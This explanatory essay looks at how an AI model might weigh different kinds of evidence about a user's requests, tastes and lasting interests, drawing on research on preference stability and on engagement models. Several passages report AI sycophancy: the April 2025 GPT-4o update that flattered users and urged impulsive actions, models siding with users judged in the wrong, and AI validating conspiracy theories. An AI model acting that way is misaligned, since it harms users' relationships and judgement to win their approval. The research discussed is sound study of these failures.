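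A low retest correlation can mean that people's preferences really changed (*drift*). It can also come from *measurement noise*, which is variation in the evidence about a preference that isn't caused by a change in the preference itself, such as when someone was tired, misread the scale or hesitated between a 6 and a 7. An assistant should follow drift and ignore noise. Suppose the student rates the certificate's importance at 9 out of 10 in March and 6 in May. Nobody can tell from these two ratings alone whether the ambition has weakened. Another rating the next morning would help, because ambitions seldom change overnight. If ratings a day apart also differ by three points, noise is enough to explain the difference between March and May.

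Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people about the importance of ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power, and asked again within minutes. Values like these change over years, so differences between the two sets of answers were mostly noise. Some people ranked all ten values. Others saw five or six at a time and picked the most and least important, and their answers were more consistent. The way a researcher asks can therefore affect how stable a person's values appear.

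Over longer periods, the timing of the fall in the correlation helps to separate the two causes. Noise lowers it by the same amount whether the gap is a week or ten years, while drift lowers it further as time passes. Anusic and Schimmack built the Meta-analytic Stability and Change model on this difference in 2016. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, of measures of risk preference, give its formula:

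r(t) = rel × (change × (stabch^t − 1) + 1)

Here r(t) is the retest correlation after t years. The reliability, *rel*, is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. *Change* is the share of that reliable part that depends on things that can change, and *stabch* is how strongly the changing part carries over from one year to the next. With a reliability of 0.6, half of the reliable part able to change and a carry-over of 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.32 after twelve, and it never falls below 0.30. Random error causes most of the first-year shortfall from 1, which someone who saw only that figure might mistake for change in people.

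The model treats an enthusiasm that comes and goes between two surveys as noise, even if it was real while it lasted. And if people construct many of their preferences only when they face a choice, there may be no settled preference for the noise to obscure. That is a good reason to be cautious about single answers, but it can't fully explain why some answers given years apart still agree.

### Lasting concerns

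The best evidence about durable interests comes from studies of values, which psychologists define as broad aims that guide a person's life, such as independence, security or helping others. A value isn't the same as an interest, because someone can prize achievement and be no better off for it. But aims like the certificate usually serve some value, and long-running surveys of values are easier to find than long-running surveys of such specific aims.

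Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Averaged over nine values, the retest correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Because the twelve-year correlation was only a little lower, most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was already there at the first retest.

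A simplified version of the model shows how much of it is noise. If the whole of the reliable part can change, the formula reduces to r(t) = R × p^t, where R is the reliability and p is the persistence from one year to the next. Neighbouring surveys were two years apart on average, which gives two equations:

R × p² = 0.533

R × p¹² = 0.441

Dividing the second by the first gives p¹⁰ = 0.827, so p is about 0.98 and R is about 0.55. Without noise, people's values would correlate at about 0.98 from one year to the next and about 0.80 over twelve years. The observed twelve-year correlation is 0.56 below 1, and noise accounts for about 0.45 of that gap, or four-fifths.

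Two equations will always fit two unknowns, so this fit proves little without a further check. For gaps of one, two and three years, the model predicts correlations of 0.543, 0.533 and 0.523, and the Dutch averages are 0.541, 0.535 and 0.525. These averages show no sign of rapid drift, but their close match to the predictions is partly luck, since the correlations for the two one-year gaps differed by almost as much as the whole predicted decline.

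The twelve-year correlation also varied with age. It was 0.47 for baby boomers but only 0.34 for millennials, the youngest group. Values are hardest to predict at the age when students are planning a first career.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports similar evidence from two German panels. In the first, researchers measured the values of 242 highly educated people with ties to the peace movement every three and a half years between 1999 and 2017. Correlations between consecutive surveys ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The second panel came from a representative household survey and covered 7,833 people between 1990 and 2016. Its correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.72.

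The lowest correlation, 0.32, was for concern for others and society over the nine years from about age 26 to 35. But the correlation for the same concern was only 0.35 over two years when the participants were in their early twenties. If drift were the main cause of these low figures, the correlation should have been much lower over nine years than over two. The household survey measured this concern with two questions on a four-point scale, so noise probably explains much of the result, and less stable concerns in early adulthood explain some of the rest.

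Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that people's values are not stable, and for average levels they are right. Among the peace activists they studied, the mean rating for order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. They also report that over 40% of the variation in the activists' scores lay within individuals, and they attribute it to personal change. That explanation is harder to accept, because variation within a person includes noise, and differences in people's long-term trends explained only about 3–6% of the total variation.

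Values also tend to last longer in people who care more about them. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured 20 values in 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation was 0.55, close to the Dutch figure. They then used quantile correlation to estimate how stable each value was at different levels of importance. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles of importance, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.92 for wealth and from 0.48 to 0.95 for the welfare of animals. Seventeen of the 20 values showed this pattern. The exceptions were mainly values to do with kindness and security, which people may act on because others expect them to, however much they personally care.

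Lake and colleagues favour the explanation that acting on a value strengthens it, so a value that someone acts on every day becomes hard to dislodge. Alternatively, people may answer carefully about the things they care about and guess at the rest, which would make measurements of minor values noisier even if those values drifted no faster. Lake and colleagues think this unlikely because their method should be noisiest for values of middling importance, whereas stability mostly climbed steadily from the least important values to the most important. This weakens the alternative but doesn't rule it out, because a comparison across a single two-year gap can't separate noise from drift.

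Among lasting concerns, the highest stability figures are for vocational interests, meaning how much people like different kinds of work, such as using tools, doing research or helping others. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents' vocational interests* (De Fruyt, Crispim and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Low and colleagues of 66 longitudinal studies. The correlation between earlier and later measurements was 0.55 to 0.58 from ages 12 to 18, 0.70 from 18 to 24, and around 0.80 from 25 to 30.

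This complicates the guess that interests outlast tastes. Preferring work with tools to work with people is a taste, at least at first. It becomes a durable interest once someone has trained for a trade and depends on it for income, much as running did for the woman who took it up because she disliked the gym. The rise in stability through the twenties fits that account, since people commit to a line of work in those years, but it may also just reflect growing up.

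### Tastes

Food preferences have some of the highest retest correlations of all. In *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population* (2017), Carbonneau, Bradette-Laplante and colleagues had 139 adults in Quebec rate their liking for 32 foods twice, about 41 days apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.84 for savoury foods and 0.86 for sweet ones. Judged by these correlations alone, food preferences would seem far more stable than values such as a commitment to justice.

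The comparison is unfair, as another food study shows. In *Assessing Food Liking*, Wanich, Sayompark and colleagues (2018) asked 70 young adults in Australia and Thailand to rate single foods twice, a week apart. Most of the questionnaire ratings had correlations between 0.40 and 0.59. When participants tasted the foods before rating them, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Liking for a single food such as ice cream is unlikely to change more in one week than liking for sweet food in general does in six. The difference is largely due to averaging, because the Quebec scores each combined 12 or 20 foods, so a rating that was too low for biscuits could cancel one that was too high for cake. If noise causes half of the variation in single ratings, it causes only a fifth of the variation in an average of four independent ratings of the same thing.

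Tastes in pictures are only moderately steady, even over two weeks. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked people to rank sets of eight landscapes or portraits by preference, then to rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most consistent group. Their pictures moved by an average of 1.1 places, compared with 1.7 for elderly people and 2.1 for children aged 3 to 6. Random rankings would have moved them by 2.6 places, so the undergraduates were roughly 60% of the way from chance to perfect consistency.

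People don't seem to need to remember their earlier rankings for their tastes to stay consistent. Pugach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease ranked many kinds of pictures about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, although they were much worse at recognising which pictures they had seen before.

These retests all covered less than two months. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) provides a long-term figure. It followed up 204 people who had taken part in a speed-dating study in Berlin in 2006. Thirteen years later, they again rated the importance of 58 characteristics in an ideal partner. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.42, almost the same as the Dutch figure for values over twelve years. Whether these preferences count as tastes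 is debatable. Liking adventurous people is a taste, but wanting someone trustworthy is also a judgement about what will make life go well. Of the eight groups of characteristics, warmth and trustworthiness had the lowest correlation, at 0.31, while adventurousness and confidence had one of the highest, at 0.47.

Driebe and colleagues also collected results from earlier, shorter studies. The correlation was 0.85 after three weeks and 0.82 after three months, but two studies found 0.51 and 0.35 after three years. A constant yearly rate of decay can't produce this pattern. If the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.51 in three years and kept falling at that rate, it would be about 0.09 after thirteen years, not the observed 0.42. The full model, in which one part of the preference fades within a few years and another part lasts, fits better. But the studies used different questionnaires and different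 people, so the curve is only suggestive.

The Berlin study contains better evidence of drift. The average correlation was 0.32 among people who had become parents since 2006 or intended to, and 0.54 among people with no children and no plans for any. Both groups answered the same questions over the same thirteen years, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

Researchers can be misled if they treat different measures of risk preference, meaning how willing someone is to take risks, as interchangeable. Bagaïni and colleagues combined 358 measures from 33 panels, with 579,114 respondents. They estimated a reliability of about 0.61 for self-reports and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a simulated balloon. An observer who had only the tasks might conclude that people barely have a stable attitude to risk.

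Different kinds of measure correlated with each other at only about 0.1 or less, and their reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. The tasks may be measuring something else, such as skill with numbers or how people respond to an artificial situation, rather than measuring willingness to take risks badly. If so, the 0.25 figure reflects how repeatable the tasks are and is very weak evidence of how long that willingness lasts.

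### Wants of the moment

To estimate how long momentary requests last, researchers compare what people choose in advance with what they choose on the spot. Retest correlations don't suit these requests, because it makes little sense to ask someone a year later whether they still want a taxi they once requested.

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to receive a week later, then let them choose again on the day. Far more people chose an unhealthy snack on the day than had chosen one in advance. Hunger also affected the advance choices. Among people choosing for a late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten.

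In *I'll have the ice cream soon and the vegetables later*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010) found a similar tendency among customers of an online grocer. The longer the delay between order and delivery, the larger the share of foods people think they should eat, such as vegetables, and the smaller the share of foods like ice cream. The study compared orders by the same customer, so the result didn't simply reflect healthy eaters planning ahead. However, the pattern did not hold between orders for the next day and orders for two days ahead. This was also not an experiment. Customers chose their own delivery dates, so the orders may have differed in purpose, with an order for next week being the main family shop and an order for tomorrow replacing whatever had run out.

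These switches reflect a want that depends on circumstances and returns when they do. Noise would produce about as many switches from chocolate to apples as from apples to chocolate, but the office workers mostly switched in one direction. Drift would leave them wanting chocolate from then on, but someone who takes the chocolate on Tuesday may well choose an apple again for the following Tuesday.

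A request can therefore be both short-lived and highly predictable. The student who takes the finished essay on weekday evenings and the outline on Sunday mornings has two wants that each last a few hours, but the pattern could continue all year. Smoking is an extreme case. In Bagaïni and colleagues' risk meta-analysis, reports of how much people smoke had a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any kind of risk-taking examined. Each cigarette satisfies a momentary want, but survey reports of the habit are more consistent than most people's stated values, and smoking damages health, which is a lifelong interest.

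### What people believe about their own stability

People aren't good at predicting how long their preferences will last, so an assistant can't reliably avoid some of these difficulties by asking them. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and tastes. People expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the last ten. In one study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

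Part of this gap could come from memory, since people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Driebe and colleagues tested this by asking their Berlin participants how their ideal partner had changed since 2006 and comparing the answers with the original ratings. The correlation between perceived and actual change averaged only 0.20. People were fairly accurate about whether they had come to care more about family, with a correlation of 0.45. But as a group they thought they now cared less about a partner's money and status, when they cared more.

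The 0.20 probably makes people look more mistaken than they are. Measured change is the difference between two noisy scores, so it contains the noise of both, and even someone with perfect insight couldn't match it exactly. The mistake about money and status is harder to attribute to noise, because random errors tend to cancel in a group average.

People also misjudge which characteristics change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated traits such as extraversion among the most fixed and thought self-esteem changed more. But in data on 166,971 people in four countries, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations between those ages, while average self-esteem ends up just 0.22 higher than it began. Respondents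 were judging people in general, so the study doesn't prove that anyone misjudges their own future. But it gives another reason not to treat "I've always been like this" as a forecast. If the student says the wish to work abroad will never change, that gives the assistant good evidence of how strong the wish is now, but weak evidence of how long it will last.

### The expected order breaks down

The main results look like this side by side:

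| Preference | Time between measurements | Result | Form of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, Dutch adults (Leijen and colleagues) | 12 years | 0.44 | Importance of each of nine values |
| Values, Australian adults (Lake and colleagues) | 2 years | 0.55 | Repeated choices of most and least important |
| Vocational interests, ages 25–30 (De Fruyt and colleagues) | Varies by study | About 0.80 | Adjusted figure from many studies |
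| Ideal partner (Driebe and colleagues) | 13 years | 0.42 | Averages of several ratings |
| Sweet and savoury food (Carbonneau and colleagues) | 41 days | 0.84–0.86 | Averages of 12 or 20 ratings |
| Single foods (Wanich and colleagues) | 1 week | Mostly 0.40–0.59 | One questionnaire rating per food |
| Pictures, undergraduates (Pugach and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 2.93, where chance is 1.37 and the maximum 4 | Rankings of eight pictures |

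Differences in stability within a layer are larger than any visible difference between layers. The same value can have a stability correlation of 0.25 among people who hardly care about it and 0.92 among people who care a great deal. Over twelve or thirteen years, people's preferences in a partner last about as well as their values in life. Single requests lapse quickly, but the circumstances that prompt them can bring them back for years.

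The figures don't support a different order either, because they aren't directly comparable. A six-week correlation for food and a twelve-year correlation for values would differ even if both preferences drifted at the same rate. Scores that average many answers look steadier than single answers, and the picture index isn't a correlation at all. The Dutch panel included people in their eighties, while the figure of 0.80 for vocational interests applies to people in their late twenties. The questions also differ, since rating how important security is requires a different sort of judgement from rating how much one likes broccoli.

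A fair test would measure all three layers in one group of people over several years, using the same question format. It would include some retests a day or two apart to measure noise, and others much later to measure drift. For requests, it would also need to record the time of day and whether the person was hungry, tired or facing a deadline, because a student who wants the essay at eleven at night may not want it at nine the next morning.

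## Choosing the evidence for each layer

When a language student asks for a finished essay at eleven at night, an assistant can learn from the wording of the request, how quickly the student copies the text, and a thumbs-up. A month later, the student might rate the same help differently. The assistant could also ask a question before writing, or rely on what other language students want or on general knowledge of how people learn. These sources can contradict each other, so a designer has to decide which to trust for each layer.

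Explicit statements are the best evidence of a momentary request, though an assistant can mistake such a request for a lasting taste. They also help with durable interests. A student who says "I want to work abroad" reveals an aim that an assistant wouldn't learn from a month of essay requests, although the statement doesn't show whether the student's grammar is improving or how long the ambition will last.

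Clicks and time spent are far more plentiful than users' statements about what they want, and they seem well suited to learning tastes. Someone who plays jazz every evening probably likes jazz. Some measures of behaviour are unreliable, as studies of risk-taking found, but a company with millions of observations can average out much of the noise. Averaging doesn't help when people regularly do things they would rather not do.

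### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The paper argues that online platforms are in the host's position because they infer what people want from what people consume.

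Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the platform, taking into account what the impulsive self will do there. The platform aims to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay. The model leaves out advertising and profit, so any harm comes from the platform misreading its users.

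A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gets something from each item, and after each one there is a probability q that it wants another. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave but stays for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. Let v be the average value of an item during the first phase, and W the value of spending the same time on something else. Then:

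expected welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the first phase and the second term covers the time when the user would rather have left. If expected welfare is negative, the user doesn't visit.

Suppose the student watches short videos after dinner. Each wanted video is worth 3, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and the student wants five videos on average, which makes q equal to 0.8. The platform now makes its videos more gripping without making them any better:

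| Chance that a video hooks the student (p) | Average videos watched | Gain to the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the student stays away) |

A company that keeps every change that lengthens sessions will move steadily down this table. Each change looks like a success until the student deletes the app. The student will accept an average session of at most 15 videos, and at that point gains nothing from having the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the starting values, as long as the platform changes only how gripping its content is.

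Alternatively, the platform might choose videos so well that the student wants nine of them. The average session is again nine videos, but the student now gains 18 instead of 6. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session lengths alone.

Gripping content can benefit the student in this model. If the value of each video rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the student does best when p is about 0.55, with a gain of roughly 11.5. A platform that maximises session length will raise p further, to about 0.94, where the gain is zero. Engagement can also mislead when nothing is gripping. A series of long instructional videos may keep someone watching only because it takes an hour to explain what could be explained in five minutes. An assistant that spreads one answer over six messages inflates engagement in the same way.

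A little extra evidence can help separate these cases. If a survey finds that the student wanted to watch five videos but watched nine, the four unwanted ones imply that p is 0.8. However, eliminating unwanted viewing would be a poor goal, because someone who never opens the app also has none.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, so it gives no weight to any fun the impulsive self has with the last four videos. A hedonist would object, and so might anyone who thinks an unplanned attraction can benefit a person. The assumption is more plausible for chips and late-night scrolling than for an unplanned hour of jazz. When people have little temptation to choose against their own judgement, time spent is still decent evidence of taste.

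### Steering a system by behaving differently

People who know that software learns from their behaviour can change what they do to teach it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In the main example, a person opens a music service while working and wants calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The person's reflective self decides whether to start listening to a recommendation, and their impulsive self determines how long they listen. Because the singer's songs keep people listening for longer, a service that maximises engagement tends to recommend them.

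The listener can refuse to play the singer, but refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Suppose that during work a calm piece is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing the song costs 8 immediately and gains 2 on each later recommendation, so it takes four later recommendations to break even. In Shirali's terms, refusing pays only if the listener's effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead they plan, satisfies:

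horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If the singer's songs were worth 9, the required horizon would be 10. Correcting the system is therefore harder to justify when the listener loses less from each wrong recommendation. Listeners who don't look far enough ahead play the singer's songs, and the service keeps recommending them. This result applies when enough other people prefer the singer to shift the service's default toward those songs, so how hard it is for one listener to correct the system depends partly on other listeners' tastes.

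A small button for signalling disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance, because the listener could send the signal without giving up the music. If the singer's songs hold attention twice as long as calm music and each press reduces the listener's utility by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

The service in this example has correctly learned a taste but applied it to the wrong request. On another evening, the same listener might be happy to hear the singer for hours. With an AI assistant, the listener can type "something calm, I'm working", which is easier than spending a week deliberately skipping songs to change the recommendations. But this request only helps if the software gives it more weight than the listening history. Shirali makes a similar point about a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating them, which can delay real progress.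 His results are theoretical and assume that users know what each option is worth to them and that the system already has information on how each type of user behaves.

### Approval on the spot

Rating an answer takes more thought than clicking on the next video. Right after getting an answer, people can judge whether it did what they asked and whether they liked its manner, so an immediate rating is useful for learning about requests and tastes. But they usually can't yet know how the answer will affect an exam result or a friendship.

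This limitation became a problem for everyone who used ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

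Before the release, some of the expert testers who try out new models by hand reported that this one "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company trusted the users over the testers and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers and how much people used the model, which was much the same kind of evidence that OpenAI had used to train the update. A trial like this will make a model look better if it has learned to win users' immediate approval.

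In its first account, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Each rating was evidence about how one person received a particular answer, but training used the ratings to shape a default personality for everyone. Even people who disliked flattery and had never rated an answer got the more flattering version.

The two accounts differ about the cause. The first attributes the shift mainly to a focus on short-term feedback. According to the second, several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data was, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the shift together. OpenAI thinks the clicks "likely" amplified it, but hasn't published an experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes. The episode is stronger evidence about testing than about training, because it shows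 that favourable ratings can coexist with behaviour that a company considers bad enough to withdraw within days.

### What happens after a good rating

Later experiments examined the gap between approval and its consequences more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

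They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person, and 75% of the letters in the disapproving condition included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% in the endorsing condition.

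Yet people preferred the endorsement. Across the experiments, they rated its quality 9–15% higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to come back. Training the model on these ratings would teach it to endorse people more.

The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. A crowd had judged the imagined conflicts, but no one had judged the real ones, so some participants who came away surer that they were right may have been right. The study also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it can't show how many friendships suffered.

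Records of ordinary use contain some evidence of what people do later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

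However, ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that a user had already adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and then regretted it. The AI had done what they asked, but they had lost something in the relationship. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

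Regret is not a reliable sign of harm, though. In a similar number of cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most people in these cases said they still believed the theories. Many would presumably have given a good rating if a developer had asked them for a second one a month later. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, so they probably missed people who regretted a message and told a friend instead.

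The researchers also suggest that people may give high ratings simply because they like to defer to someone else. If so, the ratings are accurate evidence of a taste, but a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give that taste against the user's other interests. Replacing human raters with software doesn't avoid the decision. In the researchers' tests, a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

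The longest of these studies suggests that people can want more of something even as they like it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people over four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of AI models to increase or decrease their relationship-seeking behaviour. Relationship-seeking models were appealing at first but became less so over the four weeks, while signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. Using the models for four weeks had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

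Given this result, a company that measured attachment and plans to return would conclude that its product was improving, while one that measured enjoyment would conclude that it was getting worse. The result resembles Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to pursue something and finding it appealing. If only finding it appealing benefits a person, repeat visits can be poor evidence even of personal tastes, the layer for which behaviour seemed the most suitable evidence.

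Ratings given later are better evidence about durable interests because some of the consequences have arrived by then. But they are scarce, and people often misremember how they used to feel. A year of use may also have changed the standards by which the person judges the assistant, a possibility studied in formal models of AI influence. For the student, results from unaided practice would be more direct evidence of progress than any rating, although they wouldn't show whether the certificate is still worth having.

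### Asking

A good question can separate layers that are mixed together in a user's behaviour. A student can answer "Is this to hand in tonight, or do you want to practise for the exam?" in five seconds, and the assistant would learn more from the answer than from a month of copied essays. But the assistant has to recognise that it needs to ask, and then use the answer well.

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, tested this with 21 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model had to help simulated users it knew nothing about with problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning. The users had hidden preferences about how an explanation should go, such as how much jargon to include or how much reassurance they needed. A model could ask questions for up to five turns, and the users answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. The researchers compared the result with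 a generic answer and with an answer the same model gave after receiving the full list of preferences:

score = 100 × (match after asking − match of generic answer) / (match with full list − match of generic answer)

A score of 0 means asking achieved nothing, and 100 means it worked as well as being told everything. Of the 210 combinations of model and task, 61 (29%) scored below 0, meaning the attempt to personalise made the answer fit the user worse than no attempt. The highest score was 40.3.

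One reason is that the models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Another is that adapting to a person made it harder to get the answer right. Accuracy was 65.2% for generic answers, 61.8% when the models had the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore came from using the preferences, and the rest from the extra conversation. Accuracy fell sharply in competition mathematics but improved on some social reasoning tasks.

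These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions. The test also covers only tastes in communication, and Li and colleagues didn't examine preferences that change or conflict. But their set-up does include preferences that depend on the situation. A user may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain language during their own medical emergency. If an assistant asks once and saves "likes technical terms", its note will be accurate for studying but unhelpful in the emergency.

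People are poor judges of how long their aims will last, so their answers to questions about durable interests can be unreliable. For example, a student facing a midnight deadline may give a different answer the next morning.

### Learning from other people

An assistant with no evidence about a new user can start from what people in general prefer. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built such a starting point for an assistant that offers help without waiting for a request. Language models played 1,000 invented people going through a week of daily activities and reacting to the assistant. The researchers trained a small model on these interactions, using labels for five kinds of preference, including when to interrupt and how much to do without permission. They then used each simulated person's feedback to adapt the model to that person.

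Most of the improvement came from the general training. The assistant's decisions about whether to speak up matched what users wanted 14% of the time before it and 82% afterwards. Adapting to individuals raised this to 88%. A hundred invented people were nearly as useful as a thousand. Adding records of recent interactions to the model's input, a common way to personalise an assistant, lowered the overall quality rating from 0.92 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the model used the records badly.

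However, the assistant seems to have partly learned patterns specific to one simulator. GPT-4.1 played the users in the main test, and agreement about timing fell to 55% when Claude Sonnet 4 played them and to 40% with Llama-3.1-70B. Xuan and colleagues also ran a study with 30 real people, who more often preferred the personalised responses and reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted. These results are encouraging, but they are again evidence of how people felt at the time.

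Data from similar people are most useful for learning tastes, because a wrong guess about a new user does little harm and the user can correct it. These data are riskier for durable interests because a whole group can share a bad habit. If most students in a course hand in AI-written essays, an assistant will correctly predict that a new student wants one too, but providing it would not serve the student's interest in learning.

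General knowledge of what is good for people doesn't have this problem, since an assistant can know that practice improves grammar even if nobody on the course practises. It is the only source here that can reveal a threat to someone's interests before they have said, done or regretted anything. But it describes people on average, and an assistant relying on it can easily move from facts about means to assumptions about ends. "Writing your own essays will help you pass" is a fact about means, while "You ought to learn this language" assumes an end that the student may have given up. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own. A designer who accepts this can still use general knowledge to work out what serves a person's aim, provided the aim comes from that person. Objective-list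 theorists would object to that restriction, because they hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

The table gives the layer for which each source is most useful, though most of them carry some information about the others.

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | Momentary requests, and which durable aims a person has | People may state a passing wish as a lasting one, or ask for something that undermines their own aim |
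| Clicks and time spent | Tastes, where nothing tempts people against their judgement | A long session can mean enjoyment, compulsion or padding |
| Ratings given at once | Whether an answer met the request and had a welcome manner | People rate flattery highly before they know its consequences |
| Ratings given later | Durable interests | They are scarce, and people who still believe something false may feel no regret |
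| Results, such as unaided practice scores | Progress towards a durable aim | They don't show whether the person still wants the aim |
| Direct questions | Tastes, and telling one layer from another | Models may ask too little and use the answers badly |
| Data from similar people | A first guess about tastes | The person may be unusual, or the group may share a harmful habit |
| General knowledge of what is good for people | Threats to durable interests that the person hasn't noticed | It can impose an aim that the person doesn't have |

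## Setting how fast each layer is updated

An assistant can have good evidence about a student and still learn from it at the wrong speed. If it gives one tired evening as much weight as months of practice, within a week it will forget the certificate the student is working toward. It also has to give tonight's request more weight than last month's, or it will answer the old request instead of the new one. Economists and engineers long ago solved a simple version of this problem, in which a quantity drifts at random and every measurement of it contains some error.

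### Deriving the update speed

Let x be how much the student wants something, on any numerical scale. Between one observation and the next, x moves by a random amount that averages zero and has variance q, where variance means the average squared size of the movement. The assistant never sees x. It sees y, which equals x plus a random error with variance r. So q measures drift and r measures noise. After each observation, the assistant revises its estimate:

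new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

K is the update speed. At 0, the assistant ignores a new observation; at 1, it adopts the observation and forgets everything earlier. For values in between, the latest observation has a weight of K, the previous one K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on, because each new observation multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − K.

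The best K depends on how uncertain the old estimate is. Let P be the variance of its error just before the new observation. Engineers track moving objects from imperfect readings with a method called the Kalman filter, and a textbook chapter, *The Kalman Filter*, gives its weight on each new reading:

K = P / (P + r)

Using the observation reduces the error variance to (1 − K)P, and drift then adds q before the next one. After many observations the reduction and the addition cancel out, so P = (1 − K)P + q, which means that KP = q. Rearranging the formula for K gives P = Kr / (1 − K). Combining these and writing λ for q / r, the drift variance divided by the noise variance:

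K² / (1 − K) = λ

K = (√(λ² + 4λ) − λ) / 2

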